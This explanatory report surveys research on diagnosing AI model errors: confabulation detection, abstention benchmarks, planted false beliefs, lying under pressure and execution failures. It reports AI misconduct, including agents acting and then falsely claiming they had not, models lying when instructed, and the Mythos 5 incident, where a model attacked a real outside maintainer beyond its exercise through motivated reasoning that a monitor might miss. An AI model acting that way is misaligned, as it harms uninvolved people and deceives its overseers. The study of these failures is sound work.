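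Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy 79% of the time. The figure was only 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording, which counts rephrasing as uncertainty. These models are now old, but the calculation can be applied to any model that can answer the same question repeatedly.

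For longer texts, the method splits the text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measures how much the answers vary. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this also worked better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true. It takes many more calls to the model, which has led to variants that use less computation, such as the Bayesian estimate in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025).

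The test has no universal cut-off above which an answer counts as a guess. Anyone using it has to set one based on questions with known answers, preferably ones similar to those the model will get.

### High entropy without a missing fact

Sometimes the grouping is wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method groups answers only if each implies the other, and 1998 doesn't imply 1 October. It therefore put them in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although all the answers were right. The investigator should read the groups before trusting the score.

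In other cases the answers really do disagree, but not because the model lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. Counting letters is difficult for models because they receive text as tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same developer that generates reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Spelling the word out might also have helped DeepSeek-V3, though a source document would not have.

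When a model's answers vary, one of them may still be right, as with the cancer drug sotorasib. High entropy therefore shows only that the answer is unstable. To call it a confabulation, the investigator also needs evidence that the model lacks the fact or can't recall it, which the passage-completion test is meant to provide.

### Low entropy and a wrong answer

The opposite failure, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, is more dangerous because consistent answers look trustworthy. Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to catch errors that a model repeats because they were in its training data. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that the method also misses some errors on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly.

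As in the group's 2024 study, they took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after a short introduction. One introduction imitated a child who needed help with a school project, and the other was the story of Bob, the weak student. Both included an example question with its answer. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

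The cut-off between certain and uncertain answers was the one that gave the fewest misclassifications, meaning wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Even with this cut-off, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain. Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and of at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Errors by a 27-billion-parameter model were about as certain as those by a 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

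Chance alone doesn't explain these confident errors, because they recur on the same questions more often than randomly chosen errors would. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27% when the team measured certainty by token probability, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with under 3%. Something about these questions makes the model confidently wrong, but the experiment doesn't show what.

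A stricter cut-off catches more of these errors but also withholds more right answers, because many of those came with low certainty too. Rewording the question is a better check. The models had already shown that they could answer these questions, so entropy near zero doesn't justify calling an error a false belief unless the model also gets other wordings wrong.

A detector of this type may do well in published tests largely because it flags answers that openly express doubt, such as those beginning "I'm not sure", which readers can recognise without a detector. Kim and colleagues found that seven methods based on uncertainty gave these answers their highest average score, 0.61, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones.

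### How often models abstain

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026. The questions were split equally among four types: questions about invented people, places or works; questions about events after the model's training data ended; questions about real but obscure facts; and questions asking for a value that the researchers had blanked out of a document. The models had no web search and answered without thinking first.

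The models abstained or hedged in 28% to 86% of their answers. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unqualified and right | Unqualified and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |

Which of the two Claude models did better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If hedged answers count as abstentions, Claude 5 Sonnet scores higher with a penalty of 1 point per error, at −5.7 per 100 questions against −8.4 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. With a penalty of 3 points, Haiku scores higher, at −31 against −38. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.6. Half of the questions had no right answer that a model could give,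 so the test favours caution more than everyday use would. On the obscure but real facts, about 24% of all responses were right and unhedged, and refusing every obscure question would have lost them.

A model that abstains often does not necessarily judge its own answers well. Claude 3 Haiku abstained or hedged about as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but its stated confidence in the answers it did give was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Şenol and colleagues found no reliable relation between the two abilities across the 14 models, though that is too few to rule one out. They sorted the responses automatically, and human coders' check of 560 responses suggested that the automatic sorting exaggerated the differences between models.

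Developers can train models to abstain. Şenol and colleagues cite work in which 7-billion-parameter models trained this way sometimes did better on abstention tests than models ten times their size without that training. They also cite evidence that post-training can make a model refuse questions it could answer while still answering others it can't. Anyone who trains or prompts a model to abstain should therefore test it both on questions it ought to answer and on questions it ought to decline. A lower error rate alone could just mean that the model answers fewer questions.

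### Agents that should not act

An agent that makes up a missing detail may book the wrong flight. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent had everything it needed. The other version differed in a single respect that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. The agent passed a pair only if it acted in the first case and refused or asked for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

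The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but abstained in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have abstained. The study dates from mid-2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

There was again a trade-off between acting and abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly 92% of the time but abstained correctly only 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79%) than at acting (76.5%). Abstention improved from one generation to the next in the Claude and Gemini families, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

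Only some of these failures are confabulations. An agent that fills in a missing account number has invented a fact. But in tasks where the problem emerged along the way, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received a tool result that revealed the problem. In those cases the agent had the information in its context and went ahead anyway, so the investigator should test for an execution error instead.

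An agent's final message can also mislead. In 2.6% of the cases where it should have abstained, the agent acted and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The investigator therefore has to check the action log as well as the final message.

### How close this is to a human lapse

A failure to recall a stored fact can resemble a human lapse, but the gap it leaves doesn't explain the invented answer.

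No model can have learned facts about invented people and places, so every model had the same gap. Yet their scores on questions about them, which combine abstention, avoidance of false claims and calibration, ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 out of 1. Models might differ in how well they detect a gap as well as in how they respond to it, and evidence on internal signals of familiarity is relevant to that. But the small models in Kim and colleagues' tests often expressed doubt once the prompt included a sentence allowing it, though their stored knowledge hadn't changed. How a model responds to a gap is therefore partly a policy, a learned tendency that training and instructions can change.

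In Reason's terms, that policy looks more like a rule-based mistake, such as the nurse's reliance on red allergy bands, than a lapse. Always giving an answer is a good rule when answers are marked only right or wrong, but a bad one when a pharmacist is going to use the result. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison with students who bluff in exams but learn outside school that admitting uncertainty has value.

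Reducing invention when nobody has a source at hand therefore requires marking that penalises errors, training the model to abstain, or filtering out answers with high entropy. The pharmacist can do a simple version of this filtering by asking for the citation ten times in separate conversations. If the names differ, the citation is not worth using. If they agree, it still needs looking up, because the model may be repeating a wrong answer.

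## Recognising a false belief, and a statement the model does not believe

Asking ten times would tell the nurse little about why the model approved Augmentin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, because the ten answers would agree. Consistent answers suggest a false belief, but a model can also repeat a falsehood because an instruction calls for it or because the truth would make a task harder to finish. In those cases, correct information won't fix the error as it should with a false belief, because the model already treats the statement as false.

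### Falsehoods learned from the training text

Some false beliefs come from errors in the training text. Many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that predicts text well will tend to write it too. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such errors imitative falsehoods and built a benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021), to measure them. The large models of the time answered its questions much less truthfully than people did. Lin and colleagues thought that scaling models up was unlikely to solve the problem, and in early results larger models did repeat misconceptions more often.

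Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that the trend reversed as models grew further. Most leading models now score well on tests of this kind. One likely reason is that people also correct famous misconceptions, and a larger model learns both the misconceptions and the corrections. But an error in an old prescribing guide may never have been corrected. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, so an investigator should still suspect this cause when a model makes errors about specialist material.

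### Testing the Augmentin answer

Besides giving the claim stably and using it when it reasons, a model with a false belief should hold on to the claim when someone challenges it. For the Augmentin answer, the full test could go like this:

1. Run the rewording test, and include pairs such as "Does Augmentin contain a penicillin?" and "Is Augmentin free of penicillin?" A model that says yes to both is agreeing with the question and may have no view on the drug.
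2. In a new conversation, set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For example, ask for the allergy checks that a pharmacy program should run before it releases Augmentin. A fresh start is important because a model tends to stay consistent with whatever it has already written.
3. Challenge the claim. Ask whether the model is sure, ask it to reason from the drug's ingredients, and then tell it that authoritative sources disagree. Put the same challenge to a true claim of similar difficulty. If the model abandons both, it is deferring to the user, and its retreat is poor evidence about what it believed.

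### Planting a false fact on purpose

With an error found in the wild, nobody knows for certain why the model makes it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, removed that uncertainty by putting the falsehoods there themselves. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Standing instructions at the start of the context assert the falsehood. The team had another model write 20 versions, as convincing as possible, and used the most effective.
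- **Mechanistic editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit changes the parameters tied to a particular subject, so that, say, the right temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The model trains further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the falsehood as true. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.

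They then checked whether the model used the planted fact where it was only indirectly relevant. For the cake temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, give the safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Prompted models and document-trained models both applied the falsehood in all three kinds of task. One model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed this test, often planting one consequence of the fact without the rest.

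The team challenged the models more forcefully than a user who asks "are you sure?". They told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They gave it a text containing the planted claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim. Document-trained models mostly maintained it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing supporting details from the invented world.

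How well a planted fact held depended on how plausible it was. The table shows the results for document training. The last column refers to a probe trained specifically to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. The team ran this probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Could the probe pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held | No |
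| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held | In two of five subject areas |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed | Yes |

The gravity case shows how inconsistently a model can hold a planted belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An investigator who ran only one of those tests would get a clear answer that the other test contradicts.

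Extra thinking made almost no difference. The team planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to think before it answers, then told it to look for contradictions and let it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one run, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Since thinking often fixes recall failures, an answer that is still wrong after thinking is a little more likely to reflect a false belief.

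### Which tests separate belief from going along

A falsehood in the prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model keeps whatever it had learned about cakes. This makes prompting a useful comparison, because it is close to a known case of a model going along with a claim. Challenging the models on the planted claim separated the prompted ones from the document-trained ones. Their use of the claim in related tasks did not, and neither did a standard truth probe, which classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false in both groups, except for the most blatant errors.

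The treatment plan that included Augmentin is weaker evidence of a false belief than it seems, because a sentence in the hospital's standing instructions could have produced the same plan.

Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it, so the specially trained probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

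The measures are harder to reconcile in a follow-up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a tag, to make the model accept any new claim placed in the tag. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model used the fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9%. Under push-back, it gave up these facts more often than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs. Yet the tagged falsehoods looked like true facts when measured by how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity. In the original model, the same falsehoods clearly registered as false.

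Whether that model believed the tagged facts depends on what a belief is. Slocum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a belief can be more or less deep, and one that gives way under pressure is shallower. Someone who thinks of a belief as an internal state that represents the world would give more weight to the internal reading. An investigator choosing a remedy can mostly leave this question open, because they need to predict behaviour, namely whether the model will use the false claim again and whether a correction will hold.

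### Believing one thing and saying another

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Earlier tests often mixed the two, so a model that knew more looked more honest. MASK has about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Testing a model on one of them takes three steps:

1. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and record its statement, S. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include a request for disinformation, a half-written text that already contains a falsehood, and an earlier lie that the model has to defend.
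2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
3. Compare. The model lied if S differs from B. Its belief is inaccurate if B differs from the truth.

Suppose the proposition is that Augmentin contains a penicillin, and the pressure is an instruction to reassure a manufacturer's customers.

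| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does | It does | Accurate | Honest |
| It does | It doesn't | Accurate | Lie |
| It doesn't | It doesn't | Inaccurate | Honest |
| It doesn't | It does | Inaccurate | Lie |

In the bottom row, the model's output is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answer. The nurse's model probably belongs in the row above, but nobody has yet asked it the neutral question without the hospital's instructions in the context.

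In MASK's March 2025 results, ten models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Newer models may do better or worse. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The results give no sign that scale makes models more honest, though some of the fall may come from the scoring. A model whose neutral answers disagree has no belief to contradict, so MASK can't mark it as lying, and smaller models are less consistent.

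MASK also assumes that the model intends someone to believe the false statement. Ren and colleagues built that intent into the situations but did not check whether the model had it, and the model might have been treating the task as a writing exercise. When they later questioned GPT-4o about its statements, in a way meant to take it out of its assigned role, its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could tell its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive. The automatic marking also disagreed with human marking in about one case in seven, so an investigator using the method on a handful of failures should read the answers.

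### What changes inside a model told to lie

If a model that lies still represents the truth internally, a probe might detect the lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models honest, neutral and deceptive instructions and had them judge whether simple statements, such as "Tokyo is in Japan", were true. The instruction to deceive reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on plain affirmative statements from 97% to 10%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B still got 92% right, so the instruction had little effect on it.

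In Llama and Gemma, internal activity under the deceptive instruction differed sharply from activity under the honest one, especially in the early and middle layers of the series that processes the text. Activity under the honest and neutral instructions was much alike. Probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the model retains its knowledge of the fact and changes the answer late in processing.

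That may well be so, but the probes can't show it.

The team trained a separate probe for each instruction, using the model's instructed answer as the target. A probe that outputs "False" for Tokyo may therefore be detecting only the answer the model is about to give, not an internal representation of the truth. A better test would be to train the probe under honest instructions and apply it unchanged to the deceptive ones. Even those results would call for caution, because in the work on planted facts a persuasive prompt was enough to flip a standard truth probe.

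### Violations

The three-part mapping from human error to model failures leaves out violations, which are deliberate. An insincere statement isn't always a violation. A model that writes a false leaflet on request is following the user's instruction, though it may be breaking an honesty rule that its developer trained into it. To classify a statement as a violation, the investigator has to identify the rule the model broke and show that the model recognised the breach rather than misjudged the facts.

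The best-studied case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

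During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack was a mistake, because the plan was based on a false belief.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They started from the summary of earlier work that the model relies on when its context fills up. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

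After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to proceed, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 replays.

### Does this rule out a mistaken belief?

It rules out the simplest kind of false belief, since a model that attacked only because it lacked a fact should have stopped once it had the fact. But a false belief could still have formed during the task. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had seen supported this. An answer given at the start is therefore a poor guide to what the model would have said when it acted.

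Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification that Mythos 5 gave, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a task continue, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

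A deliberate violation is also hard to establish. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the thinking contains neither a false belief about harm nor a decision to accept it. The gap between what a model says and what it does also depends partly on the question it is asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them.

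The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason, but they think the problem had little effect on their findings about Mythos 5.

On this evidence, no single label fits the incident.

If the model insists in its thinking that the maintainer is simulated, the failure looks like a mistake, though more facts won't correct it. If the model recognises that the maintainer is a real person and goes ahead anyway, the failure is a possible violation. If the thinking doesn't mention whether the maintainer is real or simulated, the cause is unclear.

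The behaviour recurred in a wider test with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 held back, the reasons in its thinking were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

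A separate set of incidents, which Anthropic examined in September 2026, has a simpler explanation. The test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In these cases the investigator finds an input fault before considering what the model believed, even if the model should have noticed the signs that its instructions were wrong.

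### Correcting a belief, and correcting a statement

To address a false belief, a developer can correct the training data or edit what the model has learned. If a method that instils a falsehood can also instil its correction, the planting experiments suggest how to do this. Training on many varied documents changes a belief more deeply than editing one association in the parameters, and it works better than training on paraphrases of one text. Afterwards the developer should repeat the indirect tasks and the challenges, because a model may state the correction and still put Augmentin in the plan.

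Two findings are reasons for care when correcting a false belief by training on documents. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general ability tests held steady. Correcting a belief this way might therefore lead to new confabulations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used documents to teach models that reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well, is acceptable. This was supposed to keep the models from becoming broadly misaligned when later training taught them to exploit loopholes. The models spoke well of reward hacking after reading the documents, but the later training still made them broadly misaligned. Document training worked predictably for new associations but was unreliable when it had to override old ones. Their case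 concerns a value more than a fact, but correcting a false belief also means overriding what the model has already learned.

A nurse or pharmacist can't retrain the model but can paste a reliable source into the prompt. They should then check that the model still follows the source after a few turns of argument, because models abandoned claims supplied in a prompt most easily.

The remedy for insincere statements is honesty training or removing whatever rewards the falsehood. Ren and colleagues tried two simple measures on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% in the smaller version and 8.8% in the larger. Training that pushed the model's internal activity towards its pattern under honest prompts raised the score by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively, but neither measure stopped the lying. Developers who train for honesty also need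 a test that they didn't use in training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not mentioning the tag as its source, and concede that this made their measure of belief harder to trust.

For violations, the replays support stating the prohibition outright, since a direct ban stopped most attacks while 16 true statements about the maintainer had no effect. Reading the model's thinking is a limited safeguard. In one of the separate incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. AISI concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

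## Finding errors of execution in instructions and long tasks

A doctor's letter gave the dose as 0.5 milligrams, but a model's summary gave it as 5. The model had the right figure in its context, so a missing fact or false belief probably didn't cause the error. The model may have failed to carry out a step it was able to do.

An investigator can test for an error of execution by ruling out the other explanations one at a time. The investigator puts every fact the task needs into the context, spells out the steps, and checks that the model can do each step on its own. If the model still fails the whole task, the error is probably one of execution. A model has few chances to make such an error when it copies a single dose, so researchers study these errors in tasks that repeat a simple step many times.

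### A task with the knowledge and the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task of this kind. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total that starts at 0, and reply with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the right replies are 88 and then 57. The model thus gets both the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the user's choice of words.

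The team tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters and thinking switched off. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones from the same family, although the task needs no stored knowledge.

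The first turn is easier than the others, because adding a number to zero only means copying it. Separate tests of each operation give better evidence that the models had the necessary skills. Models that only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers, were nearly perfect over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and it declined faster in the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty keeping track of the total while looking up words.

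Each total is scored as right or wrong, but an investigator can often learn more from the wrong number. Suppose the running total is 57 and the next word, "doubt", is worth −64. The right reply is −7.

| Reply | What probably happened | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | The model left out the addition | Lapse |
| 25 | It used the −32 that belongs to "cable" | Slip |
| 121 | It added 64 instead of subtracting it | Slip |
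| −17 | It made an arithmetic error | Slip, if it gets the sum right on its own |

The scoring program marks a correct calculation wrong if the answer is in the wrong format. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total belonged. Format errors of this kind affected roughly a tenth of samples overall, so it is worth reading some failures before attributing them all to execution.

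### Why errors build up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The length at which this falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, H is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, H is −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693 steps. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy on single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

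The formula assumes that p stays constant, but in practice it changes. A model whose success rate falls to 50% by turn 15 has averaged about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below its accuracy at the start. Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn, comparing each reply with the model's own previous total so that earlier mistakes didn't count again, and found that it fell as the task went on.

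The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier reply was correct, so length matters. It fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that this effect arises because training rewards likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a transcript full of errors contains more errors.

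Model size helped with only one of these causes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased.

People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, so this pattern has no obvious counterpart among the human error types. It also affects how to count failures. If a transcript contains twenty wrong totals, the first may have helped cause the other nineteen, so it is the one to diagnose.

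Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three agent tests with more realistic tasks. They estimate that it fits about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These figures are rough because deciding whether a step in such a task was correct takes judgement, and an agent may also repeat an action because its plan is bad.

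The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Agents that notice and undo their errors can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts.

### When thinking removes the error

When thinking was switched on, earlier mistakes no longer made the Qwen3 models more likely to make new ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. One possible reason is that their later training rewarded succeeding at a task more than continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the software removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model worked through each turn afresh. Asking the Gemma models to reason step by step did not have the same effect.

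Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without thinking, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six words when the user named many at once. With thinking, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All of these are 2025 models.

The comparison with a human slip is weaker here. The nurse who picked up the wrong box could have picked up the right one under the same conditions. A model that can add seven numbers only by writing down its working is more like a person who can do long multiplication on paper but not in their head. If thinking removes an error, the investigator has found a remedy, but should check whether the model ever gets the same step right without thinking before calling the error a slip.

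### A single instruction

Many instruction failures involve a single simple rule, such as leaving out certain words or ending with a set sentence. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) studied whether anything inside a model predicts such a failure. They combined five types of instruction with the same 100 writing tasks and gave the resulting prompts to four models of about 4 to 13 billion parameters. Then they trained a probe on each model's internal activity after it had read the prompt but before it produced any text.

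On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probe scored a success above a failure in 74% to 88% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The outcome on these tasks was therefore partly predictable before the model wrote its first word. This doesn't fit well with a slip that starts well and then goes astray, like Norman's drive to the fish store. It suggests that how the model processes the prompt can matter as much as what happens while it writes.

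When Heo and colleagues tested the probe on a type of instruction it had not seen in training, the figure fell to between 50% and 56%. Training on 25 types instead of five didn't help. They found no general signal that a model was about to fail to follow an instruction. The first result may partly come from the probe recognising the type of instruction, since some types were easier than others. For example, Phi-3, one of the models, followed one type every time.

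The team also changed the models' internal activity along the direction the probe had found. Success rates rose from 57–71% to 59–74%, while random changes lowered them. The direction depended more on the prompt's phrasing than on the difficulty of the task or instruction, so rewording an instruction is a reasonable first thing to try. But the gains were small, and Llama 2 and the other models in this study are years behind today's best models.

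### Separating instruction errors from wrong facts

Whether an answer follows its instructions is separate from whether it is factually right. *KCIF* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of error automatically by adding an instruction to multiple-choice questions and listing the wrong outputs expected from each kind. The program records an instruction error if the model gives an option's letter when the instruction calls for its text, or gives an option's text without applying the instruction. A second list covers knowledge errors. Some outputs fit neither list, so a person has to read them.

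*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in 13 models that answered 600 business queries from supplied documents. The models ranked differently on correctness than on following instructions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 86% of the queries correctly but broke instructions 1,077 times, while o4-mini answered 78% correctly but broke instructions 812 times. Switching on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced instruction violations by 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094, while the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 8% to 3%.

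If one underlying weakness caused both kinds of error, the rankings should match more closely and thinking should help with both about equally. The evidence is only moderate, though. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested. The study also defines a correct answer as one that follows all instructions, but the marking can't have worked that way, because the best model had 660 violations in 600 answers and 88% of its answers still counted as correct.

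### Many instructions: left out or altered

Long lists of instructions make it possible to compare lapses with slips. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included 10 to 500 specified words exactly as given. If a word was missing altogether, they recorded an omission, which resembles a lapse. If the report contained only a variant, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy", they recorded a modification, which resembles a slip.

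| Model | Words included, of 100 | Omissions per modification | Words included, of 500 | Omissions per modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 2.0 | 68.9% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 1.9 | 48.9% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 4.0 | 15.4% | 14.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 24.0 | 6.7% | 34.9 |

With a list of 50 words, GPT-4o made about twice as many modifications as omissions. As the list grew, omissions became the more common error. The length of the list therefore affects the two kinds of error differently, which is a reason to count them separately.

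The table does not separate modifications from omissions cleanly. A business report would probably contain "strategic" anyway, so some modifications may be omissions in which a related word happened to appear. The program can also count a modification as an omission, because it accepted a variant as a modification only if it matched at least the first 80% of the required word. The paper gives "accountable" for "accountability" as an example of a modification, but "accountable" matches only the first nine of the required word's 14 letters, so the program would record an omission.

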